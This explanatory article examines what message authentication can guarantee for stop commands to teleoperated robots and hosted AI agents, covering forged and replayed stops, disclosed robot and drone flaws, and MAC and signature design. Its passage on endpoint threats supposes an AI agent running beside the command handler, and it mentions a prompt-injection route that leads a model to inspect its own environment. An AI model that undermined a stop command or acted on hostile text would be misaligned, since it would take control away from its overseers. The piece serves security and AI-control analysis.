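# Authenticated stop commands for AI systems: what message authentication from teleoperated robots can and cannot guarantee

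## What a trustworthy stop command requires

A stop command is a message from a person ordering a robot or an AI system to halt. On a simple factory machine, a worker presses a button that opens a circuit and cuts power to the motor. Remotely controlled robots and AI systems that run on a company's servers instead receive the order as data over a network, where an outsider may be able to forge, copy, delay or block it. Robot engineers partly address this with message authentication, in which the sender attaches a cryptographic tag to the order and the robot checks the tag before acting.

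*What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall's September 2026 article in Scientific American, describes a bipartisan bill in the US Congress that would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. The bill was still in committee at the time. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, while for AI the switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

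### Teleoperated robots and the ways they stop

Teleoperation means controlling a machine from a distance. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, defines tele-operators as robotic devices made up of sensors and actuators that a worker controls remotely. Actuators, mostly electric motors, produce movement. The teleoperation link carries the operator's commands to the robot and returns feedback, such as video.

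The main example comes from surgery. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) studied the Raven II, a research robot with two surgical arms that a surgeon controls from a console. They expected such robots to treat patients in disaster areas and on battlefields, with commands travelling over public networks and a final wireless link to a drone or satellite. In an earlier field trial in the Mojave Desert, the Raven II had already received commands over the internet and then through a wireless network relayed by a drone.

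"Stop" can mean several things on such a machine. The European Union's Machinery Regulation distinguishes a normal stop, which brings the machine safely to a complete halt and then cuts the energy to its actuators, from an operational stop, which leaves the energy on while the machine monitors and maintains its stopped condition. An emergency stop (E-stop) is meant to avert actual or impending danger. It must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Releasing the button must allow a restart but not trigger one.

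Robot makers also classify stops by how the motion ends. In Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, which follow an international electrical standard, a category 0 stop removes power immediately. Categories 1 and 2 are controlled stops that bring the robot to rest in an orderly way; category 1 then removes power, while category 2 leaves the drives powered. An emergency stop need not be category 0, since an arm that suddenly loses power can also do harm. It differs from other stops in its priority. *Safety of machinery* (2015), ISO's standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop, and that it always be available and take precedence over other functions.

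Unlike a stop command, an override replaces what the machine is doing with another instruction, such as "withdraw the tool", and the machine keeps moving. Safety therefore depends on the new instruction being a good one.

### What an AI agent is

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email on its own. An AI agent is a model together with software that lets it act. Most of that software is the harness, which is ordinary code that passes the model its messages and runs its tool calls. A tool is anything the harness can operate for the model, such as a web search or a program that edits files.

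The harness works in a loop. It sends the model the task and the history so far. If the output contains a tool call, the harness runs that tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or something interrupts the loop. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article on the company's hosted agents, describes two further parts around this loop: a sandbox, where the model can run code and edit files, and a session, an append-only log of everything that has happened.

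An AI agent has no single motor to shut off. When a stop command arrives, a response may be half written, a tool may be running, and the agent's loop may be about to start another round.

### From the button to the halt

A stop command crosses much the same stages in both kinds of system.

| Stage | Teleoperated surgical robot | Hosted AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator device | Surgeon's console | Chat app, web page or program |
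| Network | Internet, perhaps with a wireless last link | Internet, then the provider's own network |
| Command handler | Software on the robot's control computer | Code that queues the order and applies it |
| Controller | Control loop that computes the motion of each joint | Harness |
| What has to halt | Motors | Model and running tools |

The command handler is the software or circuit that receives a stop command, checks it and carries it out. On the Raven II, a single PC controls both arms. Its control loop runs 1,000 times a second and sends signals through an interface board to the motor controllers. The motors of the first three axes have brakes that grip when power is lost, so cutting the power physically stops those joints.

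A stop command can reach the app that runs an AI agent without stopping the agent. When a user of the workplace chat service Slack clicks the stop button on an agent, Slack notifies the app. According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*, the app should then stop the work, clean up, confirm to the user that work has stopped and update the session's status, which does not change automatically. Slack itself cuts off any text the agent was streaming into the conversation, so if the app failed to act on the notice, the agent could fall silent and still be working.

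With Anthropic's hosted agents, the call that sends an interrupt returns as soon as the interrupt is queued. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the session keeps running until the agent applies the interrupt, which running tool calls can delay. The interrupt then immediately stops any response in progress. It does not end the agent's open workflow runs, and any of these can keep the session running. Once the session goes idle, it reports the same stop reason as a turn that finished on its own, so an operator has to look for the interrupt's entry in the record to tell the two apart. In a session with several agents, the sender can interrupt every active thread or only a named one. Anthropic's worked example is an override, pairing the interrupt with a new message that tells the agent to fix a different problem.

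A stop command that names one session is about as narrow as an intervention gets, which matters because a data centre serves many users at once. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that where a company controls the servers that run a model, cutting their power or network connection may be enough to stop it. But in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing for policymakers, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji compare disconnecting one chip with disconnecting an entire data centre, and warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage. People are also more likely to use a stop that causes little disruption.

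### Five separate requirements

In guidance for writers of internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, reject the habit of treating security as one property. They describe it as a series of "related but somewhat independent properties". A stop command needs five:

1. It is authentic: it comes from the sender it names, and nobody has altered it.
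2. It is fresh: the sender is giving the order now, and nobody is sending an old one again.
3. It arrives.
4. The system carries it out, and everything the order covers comes to a halt.
5. Its sender was entitled to give it.

Suppose a supervisor stops a remote crane on Monday, and an outsider records the message and sends it again on Thursday. Thursday's message is authentic, because the supervisor created every bit of it, but it is stale. Encrypting the message would not prevent this because, as Rescorla and Korver point out, an attacker can retransmit a message without understanding it.

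Even an unforgeable authentication tag cannot guarantee that a stop command arrives. If someone blocks the packet in transit, a teleoperated crane has nothing to check and keeps lifting.

A stop command can arrive without being carried out, as the queued interrupt and the Slack button show. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (Shah, 2019) recounts attacks on a surgical robot that altered commands after they had passed the safety checks but before the robot executed them, so the arm made a movement that the surgeon had not ordered. European machinery law treats execution as a separate duty. Under the text on EUR-Lex, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command, and a failed wireless connection must not create a hazard.

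The sender of a stop command must be entitled to give it. This is the easiest requirement to overlook, because a valid tag looks like permission. Rescorla and Korver distinguish authentication, which identifies a party, from authorisation, which defines whether that party may perform a certain action. A hospital may know for certain which technician sent a stop command and still have no rule on whether technicians may halt an operation. For AI systems, the rule is in dispute. Feldgoise and colleagues note that some US proposals would authorise government officials to order a shutdown, and that the party with technical control of the switch may be neither the AI's developer nor its owner.

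Conversely, a robot that halts at every packet containing the word "stop" does very well on arrival and execution but has no protection on the other three requirements.

### False stops and missed stops

A stop command can fail in two ways. A false stop is a halt that no authorised person wanted, caused for example by a forged command, a faulty sensor or an accidental button press. A missed stop is a genuine stop command that fails to halt the system.

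An uncovered stop button at the foot of a shopping centre escalator halts the escalator whenever a child slaps it or a bag knocks against it, and the people on the steps stumble. A hinged plastic cover prevents nearly all of these accidental stops. But when a shoelace catches in the steps, a stranger who runs to help may lose two seconds discovering that the cover lifts, or never discover it. A better cover, such as one that gives way under a firm palm, might reduce this problem, but any protection against accidental presses risks making the button harder to press in a panic.

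The European machinery rules on EUR-Lex require that, where a hazard is involved, only a deliberate action can set off a control device. They also require emergency stops to be quickly accessible. These requirements can conflict, and for emergency stops the standards generally favour access. For example, according to ANSI, the US standards body, the ISO standard says an emergency foot pedal must have no protective cover that would block the foot. European law also tends to favour access when deciding who may press stop. Where a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls.

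Letting anyone trigger a stop works in a workshop, where anyone near enough to press the button is already inside the building and a needless halt mostly loses production time. Both assumptions are weaker when the stop command travels over a network. Shah gives the example of a rival manufacturer who attacks a software emergency stop to interrupt a competitor's entire production. In surgery, a halt can itself endanger the patient. Bonaci and colleagues list among their most surprising observations that an attacker can endanger patients by using a feature that normally makes them safer.

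Message authentication prevents unauthorized people from stopping the machine, but each check it adds can also cause the machine to reject a genuine stop command, for example because a key has expired or a clock has drifted.

### Three positions for an attacker

How well message authentication protects a stop command depends on the attacker's position in the network. Bonaci and colleagues describe two positions. A network observer listens to the traffic between surgeon and robot and inserts false messages, while the two continue to communicate directly. This attacker can cause false stops by forging a command or replaying a recorded one, but does not control whether the surgeon's own messages get through. A network intermediary relays every message, so it can drop, delay, reorder or change any of them. It can therefore cause missed stops as well as false ones, and an authentication tag cannot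 force it to pass a message on.

The remaining place for an attacker is inside the receiving computer. Software already running there may be able to read the secret key, alter the command handler or undo the halt after the check has succeeded. Bonaci and colleagues recognised this route, which they call endpoint compromise, but set it aside, reasoning that hospitals and field teams would probably monitor physical access to the console and the robot strictly. Rescorla and Korver make the same choice for the internet at large. They assume that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel but that the end-systems have not been compromised, because protecting against an attack when they have been is "extraordinarily difficult". Arkko and Farrell (2021), in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, proposed widening the assumptions to cover endpoints that are compromised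 or malicious, or whose interests do not align with those of users.

An adversary on the receiving computer is much harder to rule out when that computer runs an AI agent, because the software the operator wants to stop may already be there without having broken in. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a common arrangement in which the harness runs in the same container (a walled-off software environment) as the files it works on, next to the user's credentials. Anthropic began this way too. According to its engineering article, code that the model had written ran beside the credentials, so an attacker only needed the model to read hostile text that persuaded it to look at its own surroundings. The company later moved the harness and the credentials out of the container. This is not evidence that an agent has tampered with a stop command, but it does mean that an agent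 can run where the robotics work assumed there would be no adversary.

A robot can reject a stranger's stop command if it shares a secret key with its operator and can recognise old messages. How many of the five requirements does the same method meet for an AI agent, and does it meet any of them when the AI's own software runs on the computer that checks the commands?

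## Forged stops on links without authentication

When Bonaci and colleagues examined the Raven II surgical robot in 2015, it shared no secret key with its operator and accepted any correctly formatted packet from any source. The team called this "almost certainly a development oversight" and easy to fix, but it made the robot a useful test of what an outsider can do when commands are not authenticated.

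### Taking over a surgical robot

Bonaci and colleagues connected the surgeon's console to the robot through a network hub, so that a third computer on the same network could watch the traffic or interfere with it. Twenty engineering students aged 19 to 28 operated the console. They did a simplified version of block transfer, a standard surgical training exercise in which the trainee uses the robot's graspers to move rubber blocks across a pegboard. In the full exercise, the trainee moves six blocks across the board and back, passing each from one hand to the other in mid-air. The students moved three blocks in one direction, using whichever hand they liked. In earlier work, students and surgeons had done about equally well at simple tasks like this once they were proficient.

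The team sorted attacks by what becomes of the surgeon's intentions:

- **Intention modification:** the attacker alters, delays, reorders or drops the surgeon's commands on their way to the robot.
- **Intention manipulation:** the commands arrive intact, but the attacker falsifies the video or touch feedback, so that the surgeon does harm while reacting sensibly to a false picture.
- **Hijacking:** the robot ignores the surgeon and obeys someone else.

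The team ran separate experiments only on modification and hijacking. People coped surprisingly well with modification, although random delays of a fraction of a second made the task take about five times as long on average, based on published times from just three people. When the team altered commands in transit, participants adjusted within about a second and a half, even to a complete inversion of the arms. All five people whose ratings appear in the paper finished the task, and one of them seems not to have noticed the attack. Random mixtures of alterations were more disruptive. Participants dropped blocks, moved the arms out of the permitted workspace or triggered the emergency stop to avoid a movement they had not asked for.

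The surgeon could not adapt to hijacking, and it led directly to the emergency stop. The Raven II's software halts the whole system whenever a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden region. This "software E-stop" protects the patient, people nearby and the robot's own mechanics. The attacker could trigger it with a single packet requesting an unsafe movement. Sending the packet repeatedly could prevent the robot from ever resetting properly, which made surgery impossible.

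The attacker in this case forged a movement command, not a stop command, and the robot's safety check triggered the halt. Authenticating only the stop button would not have protected a hospital against this attack, because any message that can lead to a halt needs the same protection. Bonaci and colleagues proposed authenticating every packet as the minimum for a teleoperated robot on a public network, and their measurements suggested that this would add little overhead.

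The researchers did not propose removing the emergency stop, even though an attacker could exploit it. A more sensitive safety check catches more of the surgeon's dangerous mistakes, but it also gives an outsider more ways to halt the operation.

### Why the highest sequence number gave no protection

The Raven II checked only the sequence number on each packet from the console, and acted on a packet only if its number was higher than the latest it had received. This is sensible on a bad network because the link uses datagrams, which can be lost or arrive out of order, and an arm should not act on an old command. When the team shuffled the surgeon's packets, the robot skipped the late ones and its arms moved jerkily. When the numbers jumped ahead, the robot treated the gap as lost packets and kept operating.

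A sequence number gives a packet's place in the stream but doesn't show who sent it, and on this link it was not secret. The robot therefore accepted a forged packet with a higher number as the newest command. The surgeon's genuine packets now had lower numbers, so the robot discarded them as old until the counter wrapped around.

This let even a network observer block the surgeon's commands, because the robot discarded the surgeon's packets when they arrived. If the surgeon had noticed the arm misbehaving and sent a stop through the same stream, the robot would presumably have discarded that too. A weakness that seems to allow only false stops can therefore also cause missed stops.

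Bonaci and colleagues also suggested that the robot monitor its link and raise an alarm if it detects a second stream of commands or an unusual number of out-of-order packets. The alarm would alert the surgeon, but the robot might already have halted by then. The experiments do not show that any hospital's commercial robot had the same flaw.

### Radio remotes for cranes and hoists

Cranes are a better test of whether the Raven II was an isolated case, because their radio remotes are commercial products that have been used for decades. In *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications* (2019), Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro reviewed the product lines of 17 vendors and tested products from seven. They began with a toy crane in a laboratory and went on to full-sized machines. They drove around an area with a 10-kilometre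 radius and found more than a dozen construction sites that used such remotes, eight of which allowed tests.

Pressing a button on one of these remotes sends a short radio message, and a receiver on the machine responds by switching a relay. The receiver identifies its own remote by a fixed pairing code. Pairing prevents neighbouring cranes from responding to each other's remotes, but it was never meant to keep out an attacker. Every message contains the code, encoded the same way each time, and some units have it printed on the case. One vendor claimed in a manual that pairing "prevents messages from other radio equipment from activating any system function", but the team's tests on that vendor's equipment showed that such messages could activate functions.

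All seven products accepted replayed commands, both in the laboratory and on site. Most garage door openers guard against replay with a rolling code, which changes with each press so that an old recording should no longer work. According to Trend Micro's *Attacks Against Industrial Radio Remote Controllers*, a summary of the research, none of the inspected products used one. The full study mentions a vendor whose messages did include a rolling code, but whose receiver never enforced the check, so the code gave no protection against replay. Andersson and colleagues examined two products, from Juuko and Saga, in more detail and were able to forge arbitrary commands for both.

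When the receiver gets an emergency stop command, it opens two safety relays and immediately cuts power to the load. But the stop command is sent by radio like any other message. An attacker who could record or forge it could keep sending it and hold the machine off indefinitely, and the crew might well mistake this for a breakdown. A successful replay looks exactly like a legitimate transmission, and these systems keep no evidence that would let an investigator trace it.

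More alarmingly, in each of their field tests Andersson and colleagues could switch the machine on again after the operator had issued an emergency stop. The receiver carried out the operator's genuine stop, but a start command that the operator had not sent then undid it. The start command needed authentication, and authenticating the stop would not have helped.

The team found two further weaknesses that affect stopping. Some makers use "virtual fencing", in which the machine accepts commands only while a signal indicates that the operator is in range. On the Juuko controller this signal was an ordinary radio message, and the team forged it. The second weakness let a stranger's remote replace the operator's, after which the receiver ignored the operator until someone paired the operator's remote again by hand. The affected vendor had shipped the team's units with that feature switched off.

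Fixing such equipment is possible but slow. Some vendors issued updates, but installing one usually means reaching a receiver at the top of the machine, opening its case and attaching a cable. The researchers found a factory crane, installed in 1997, whose radio remote dated from 2012 and had not been touched since. Much of the equipment from before the study is probably still in use.

### Which robots authenticate commands today

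*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) compares six families of four-legged robots using vendors' documents, disclosed vulnerabilities and earlier research, without new tests.

| Robot | Authentication, according to Sabouri |
|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics Spot | Certificates checked in both directions; unique keys for each robot |
| ANYbotics ANYmal | Listed as certificate-based, but with no public details |
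| Unitree Go1, Go2 and G1 | Weak Bluetooth setup, with one key built into the whole fleet |
| Xiaomi CyberDog | Publicly known default username and password |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | None in the control protocol |
| DeepRobotics X30 | Not disclosed |

Spot clearly has the strongest authentication. Each robot has its own keys, so extracting one robot's keys should not expose the rest, whereas a key shared across a fleet can be extracted from whichever robot is least protected. ANYmal's position is much less certain. Sabouri gives it seven out of ten for authentication, with low confidence, and notes that the maker has not published how its authentication works and that no independent audit is public. The score is therefore closer to a guess than a finding.

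The Vision 60, a robot that US and allied forces use for patrols and reconnaissance, is a clear current example of a stop command without authentication. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, disclosed in October 2025 that the robot's control channel reportedly lacked authentication, and it published three more vulnerabilities in July 2026. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) reports that anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi can steer it and issue both its Stop and E-Stop commands without logging in. The link also lacks cryptographic checks on who sent a message and whether anyone altered it, so an attacker on the network can disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. An attacker can therefore forge a stop or keep the operator's own stop from reaching the robot. INCIBE knew of no fix.

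Many drones communicate with their ground stations through MAVLink, a protocol that can sign messages but does not do so by default. *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, a guide for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, explains that the default is intentionally open for development and testing. Whoever builds the finished drone has to secure the link. If they do not, any device that can reach the drone can order it to end its flight, which the guide equates with a crash. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) records this as a critical vulnerability, and *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists transport, emergency services and the defence industry among the affected sectors. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, also leaves users to secure the command link.

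PX4 advises owners to install the signing key before the drone connects to an untrusted network, because if someone else installs a key first, the legitimate ground station will be locked out. A few safety messages, including heartbeats, remain unsigned even when signing is on. Experts audited the signing protocol when it was drafted, but nobody has audited PX4's implementation of it.

Robot Operating System 2, the software framework used in many research and commercial robots, also supports authentication, encryption and access control, but each participant needs its own certificate and permission files. Sabouri cites evidence that this setup work leads many teams to skip security altogether, and that others configure only part of it but believe they are protected.

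A robot can also check a secret properly and still be open to strangers who can get that secret elsewhere. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take full control of the computer that moves Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid. One of them, described in The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), began over Bluetooth without pairing. Its later steps required key material, but Unitree's cloud service would release a robot's key to any valid account without checking that the account owned the robot. Unitree closed that gap in July, before the disclosure. It reportedly released firmware in September that blocks the attack, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), though Laflamme had not verified the fix.

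The same article gives early figures from a vulnerability database launched in December 2026 by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. Of 255 robot-specific records, 167 describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network with no login and no action by the user. Only 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix. The records cover only known flaws and leave out makers whose robots no researcher has studied, so they do not show what share of robots on the market is vulnerable.

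### How much harm a forged stop does

The harm depends mostly on what state the machine is in once it has halted.

A crane is the least serious of the three cases. Hoists normally have brakes that hold the load when the power fails, so a single forged stop leaves the load hanging and delays work. Repeated stops over a week are expensive, which is why Andersson and colleagues include extortion among their threat scenarios. Injury is more likely if the crane starts again while people beneath it believe it has stopped.

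In surgery, the length of the halt matters more. Bonaci and colleagues warn that any extra time in an operation may have severe consequences for its outcome and the patient's recovery. A hospital with a surgeon in the next room can probably handle one short interruption. In the disaster areas and battlefields where the team imagined these robots being used, there may be nobody who can take over. In that case, an attacker who keeps the robot halted ends the treatment.

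The harm a forged stop can do to a walking robot depends mostly on when it arrives. A robot that is standing still loses little by stopping, but one in mid-stride stays upright only by correcting its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and a stop that freezes its legs can make it fall. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres a second carries about 225 joules of kinetic energy, which Sabouri compares to a 15-kilogram weight dropped from one and a half metres. A stop command does not remove that energy, and on a staircase the robot could fall onto someone below. Sabouri argues this from the mechanics of walking and does not report an experiment in which a forged stop made a robot fall.

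So far the evidence consists of demonstrations and analysis by researchers. INCIBE, for example, lists no known exploitation of the Vision 60 flaws. Stopping is safer for some machines than for others, which counts against having every robot obey all stop commands, authenticated or not. That policy may be reasonable for a crane if the site can tolerate the interruptions, but it would be reckless for a drone in flight, where the equivalent command causes a crash.

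## How a tag exposes a forged or altered command

The Raven II and the crane remotes obeyed forged commands because their receivers could not distinguish a stranger's messages from the operator's. A receiver can distinguish them if each message carries a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute.

### Computing and checking a tag

The operator's device and the machine first need the same secret key, k. To send a message m, the operator's device computes

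t = MAC(k, m)

and sends m and t together. The receiver computes the tag again from the message it received and its own copy of k. If the result differs from t, it discards the message.

Suppose an operator sends the order "stop session 41" to a service that runs AI agents, and someone on the network changes 41 to 47. The service computes the tag for "stop session 47", finds that it does not match the tag sent with the order, and ignores the order. The tag exposes the change but cannot recover the original order, so session 41 keeps running. The calculation works on any string of bytes, whether the command is meant for an AI agent or a crane.

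A common way to build a MAC is HMAC, which uses a hash function. A hash function turns an input of any length into a value of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value. SHA-256, for example, produces 256 bits. The formula is

HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ opad) ∥ H((k ⊕ ipad) ∥ m))

where H is the hash function, ∥ joins two strings end to end, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit (exclusive or), and ipad and opad are fixed public patterns. The sender pads the key to the length of one input block, hashes it with the message, then hashes the key again with the result. The second hash is there because of a known weakness in SHA-256 and similar functions. If a sender simply hashed the key followed by the message, someone who saw the result could compute valid tags for certain longer messages without the key.

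Cryptographers call a MAC unforgeable if an attacker who has valid tags for many messages of their choosing has only a negligible chance of producing a valid tag for a new message. The definition gives the attacker many valid tags because anyone who listens to a robot's link for an afternoon can collect thousands. The proof that HMAC is unforgeable relies on assumptions about its hash function. The definition covers only new messages, so resending an old message with its old tag does not count as forgery.

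### When the receiver could have made the tag

A receiver needs the secret key to check a MAC, so it can also make one. When a surgical robot receives a stop command with a valid tag, it can rule itself out as the source, but an investigator who reads its log a month later cannot rule out the robot. The tag would look the same whether the robot or the surgeon's console had made it.

A digital signature removes this ambiguity. The sender signs with a private key, and the matching public key lets anyone check the signature but not produce one. In Ed25519, a widely used scheme, the public key is 32 bytes and the signature is 64 bytes. If a robot holds only the public key, it could not have signed the stop command in its own log, and copying every file on the robot would not let a thief sign one.

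Signatures also help when many programs share a key. *Application-level Security for ROS-based Applications*, a 2016 paper by Dieber, Kacianka and colleagues, describes such a system for the original Robot Operating System, in which programs publish messages on named topics and other programs subscribe to them. An authentication server gives every approved program on a topic the same encryption key. Subscribers can tell from that key only that a message came from somebody in the group, so each publisher also signs its messages, and subscribers check the signature against a list of known publishers.

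The team tested the design on a KUKA arm designed to work beside people. With security off, the arm would execute movement commands from a rogue program. With security on, it rejected those commands and kept to its planned path because the rogue program had never received the topic key. The test therefore provides little evidence about a rogue program that already belongs to the group, which is the case for which the design needs signatures.

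### A signed message in MAVLink 2

The drone protocol MAVLink 2 shows what a tag looks like in practice. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* calls the tag a signature, but it is a MAC, because both ends hold the same 32-byte secret key. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) describes it as HMAC, which is also not quite right. According to MAVLink's own documentation, the sender hashes the key and the message once and keeps the first 48 bits:

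tag = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key ∥ header ∥ payload ∥ checksum ∥ link ID ∥ timestamp)

Discarding the other 208 bits also prevents attackers from exploiting the weakness that HMAC's second hash guards against, because they would need to see the whole hash.

*Unified Message Model for Heterogeneous Serial Data Exchange Protocols* (2026) sets out an ordinary MAVLink message field by field, using one that reports the aircraft's attitude, meaning its tilt and heading. With signing switched on, it would look like this:

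| Part | Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 10 | Start marker, length, flags, sequence number, sender's ID, message type |
| Payload | 28 | Time since start-up, angles and rates of turn |
| Checksum | 2 | Error-detecting code |
| Link ID | 1 | Which of several links carries the message |
| Timestamp | 6 | Time in steps of 10 microseconds |
| Tag | 6 | The 48 bits from the formula |

Signing adds the fields in the last three rows, so the message grows from 40 bytes to 53. The hash covers everything except the tag itself, so an attacker who changes the sender's ID, the message type or a single bit of the payload needs a new tag. The same applies to changing the timestamp, which helps the drone recognise old messages.

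A flag in the header marks the message as signed, and software that does not support signing must drop any message with that flag. If an operator turns signing on at the ground station while the drone still runs such software, the drone will ignore every command, including a stop.

A forger without the key can only guess the tag. There are 2^48 possible tags, about 281 trillion, so a single guess succeeds with probability 2^-48, or about 3.6 in 10^15. At 1,000 guesses a second, trying every tag for one message would take about 8,900 years, and finding the right one would take about 4,500 years on average. Many links are too slow to carry that many guesses. A thousand 53-byte messages a second require 424 kilobits a second, and *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* gives a range of 19 to 250 kilobits a second for the radios that usually carry MAVLink.

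These figures assume that nobody can guess the key. Guessing a random 32-byte key is infeasible, but MAVLink also lets the owner make the key by hashing a typed phrase. Such a key is no harder to guess than the phrase. MAVLink's documentation recommends that developers strip the tags from stored flight logs so that an attacker cannot collect large numbers of them.

### Checksums catch accidents

Every MAVLink message, signed or not, contains a checksum. Like a tag, a checksum is a short value that the receiver recomputes and compares, but it involves no key and is meant only to catch interference. A 16-bit checksum misses random damage about once in 65,536 cases, which is good enough for a noisy radio. But the rule for computing it is public, so someone who alters a message on purpose can compute the matching checksum and pass the check every time.

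Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, tested this on a simulated drone controlled remotely over a 5G mobile network. A 5G network can protect the radio link, but only as far as the base station, where commands without their own protection are readable. The team assumed that an attacker had taken over a base station, without claiming that this is easy. From there, the attacker could rewrite navigation commands, and the drone followed the altered ones while the ground station showed an apparently normal session.

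The attacker changed the commands before they reached the next stretch of the network, so encrypting that stretch did not stop the attack. MAVLink signing blocked the altered commands. The ground station makes the tag and the drone checks it, so the base station does not need the key, and without it the base station cannot produce a valid tag.

The result also means that checksum checking would have protected the surgeon's commands in the Raven II study only against an attacker who altered them without recomputing the checksum. Bonaci and colleagues therefore overstated its protection when they wrote that it could easily have prevented some of their attacks, such as altering the commands in transit.

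Factory safety protocols have the same problem. OPC UA Safety carries safety-related data between machines over ordinary networks. According to the OPC Foundation's *Overview of OPC UA Safety*, it detects transmission errors with a running number, a timeout, a set of IDs and a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a kind of checksum. PROFIsafe, which does a similar job on Profibus and Profinet networks, uses the same kinds of measures.

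These measures work very well against accidents. OPC UA Safety is suitable for systems up to safety integrity level 4, the highest level, which for a continuously operating function means less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. That figure covers faults in equipment and transmission. None of the four measures contains a secret, so none can show who sent a message. The OPC Foundation states that the document "does not cover security aspects" and assumes that the communication layer underneath already provides adequate security. A factory can have both kinds of protection, but a high safety rating on a networked emergency stop does not show that the stop command is protected against forgery.

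### How ROS 2 and Spot identify the sender

Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2) sends its messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a messaging standard with an optional extension called DDS Security. In *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*, Fazzari (2019) explains that each participant has a private key and a certificate, a file in which a trusted authority confirms that a public key belongs to a certain name. Participants check each other's certificates when they first make contact and agree on a shared secret. They then protect their messages with AES-GCM, an encryption method that also adds an authentication tag. The system therefore uses slow signatures only at first contact and fast shared-key tags for later messages.

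Each participant also has a signed permissions file that lists the topics it may use, so a camera program can have a valid certificate without being allowed to publish a stop command. This works only if the programs have separate policies. In the simplest arrangement, according to ROS's *Understanding the security keystore*, every process shares one set of credentials and one policy, so the camera program has the same permissions as the stop button's program.

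All of this is off by default. ROS's *Setting up security*, a tutorial for the 2026 release, still has users switch it on and select strict enforcement themselves. Without strict enforcement, a program that cannot find its key files starts anyway, unprotected. Fazzari notes that protected programs do not communicate with unprotected ones. A misplaced key file could therefore cause a missed stop. The stop button's program would still start, but the robot's protected programs would never receive its messages.

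Apps connect to Boston Dynamics' Spot over TLS, the protocol that also protects web traffic. TLS protects everything on the connection against alteration, so Spot's commands do not need separate tags like MAVLink's. The robot presents a certificate issued by Boston Dynamics, and the user logs in with a name and password. The robot then issues a token, which the app uses to show that its later requests come from a logged-in user. Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024) states that each robot signs its tokens with its own key and that a token works only on the robot that issued it.

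According to Boston Dynamics' *Networking*, an app checks that the robot's certificate comes from Boston Dynamics but does not compare it with the robot's name. The check therefore shows that the app has reached a genuine Boston Dynamics product, but not which one. If an operator has two Spots that accept the same login, a wrong network address could send the stop to the one in the car park instead of the one on the staircase.

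None of the services that Boston Dynamics lists as open without a login can move or stop its Spot robot. That keeps strangers from halting it over the network, but it also means a new operator must log in before stopping it remotely. Spot allows six login attempts a minute for each account. This is a sensible limit on password guessing, but someone who keeps mistyping during an emergency will have to wait. These details come from Boston Dynamics' own description of Spot.

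### Shared, missing and badly paired keys

Even a sound tag gives little protection if too many devices can compute it. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* points out that MAVLink signing requires all devices in a network to share one key. Any device can then write another sender's ID into the header and produce a valid tag, so a drone cannot distinguish a stop sent by the ground station from one sent by a camera with the same key. According to MAVLink, the protocol would allow separate keys for separate connections, but its standard C and Python libraries support only one key per link.

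A key that a manufacturer shares across a whole product line, like the one built into Unitree's robots, is even worse. Sabouri also reports that researchers have demonstrated an attack that could spread from robot to robot over Bluetooth.

A missing key can be harder to notice. On drones that run the PX4 autopilot, one setting turns signing on, but PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* warns that this setting has no effect unless a key is installed. If an owner changes the setting without installing a key, the drone looks protected in its configuration but still accepts every message.

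According to the same documentation, PX4 accepts some messages unsigned even when signing is on. These include radio status reports, the positions of nearby aircraft and collision warnings, which may come from equipment that cannot sign. None of them is an operator's command, but the last two concern collision avoidance, so signing does not authenticate everything that may affect the flight.

Pairing is another problem, because two devices that don't yet share a secret can't use one to protect the message that delivers it. MAVLink's guidance is therefore to send the key only over a secure connection such as a USB cable, and never to broadcast it or forward it automatically to other links. Two versions of PX4's documentation differ on this point. In one, the drone accepts a key only over USB. In the other, it accepts a key over any link, but once signing is active the sender must sign the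 change with the current key, and the drone's motors must be disarmed. The USB rule is safer for a new drone, because under the other rule the first key can arrive over an unprotected link.

For surgery, Bonaci and colleagues suggested a simpler method. Remote operations probably have staff at both ends, who can agree on a secret by phone or text message. Spot also relies on a person to approve new equipment. The equipment registers with its own password, and the robot does not recognise it until a logged-in user accepts the request.

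### What the check costs

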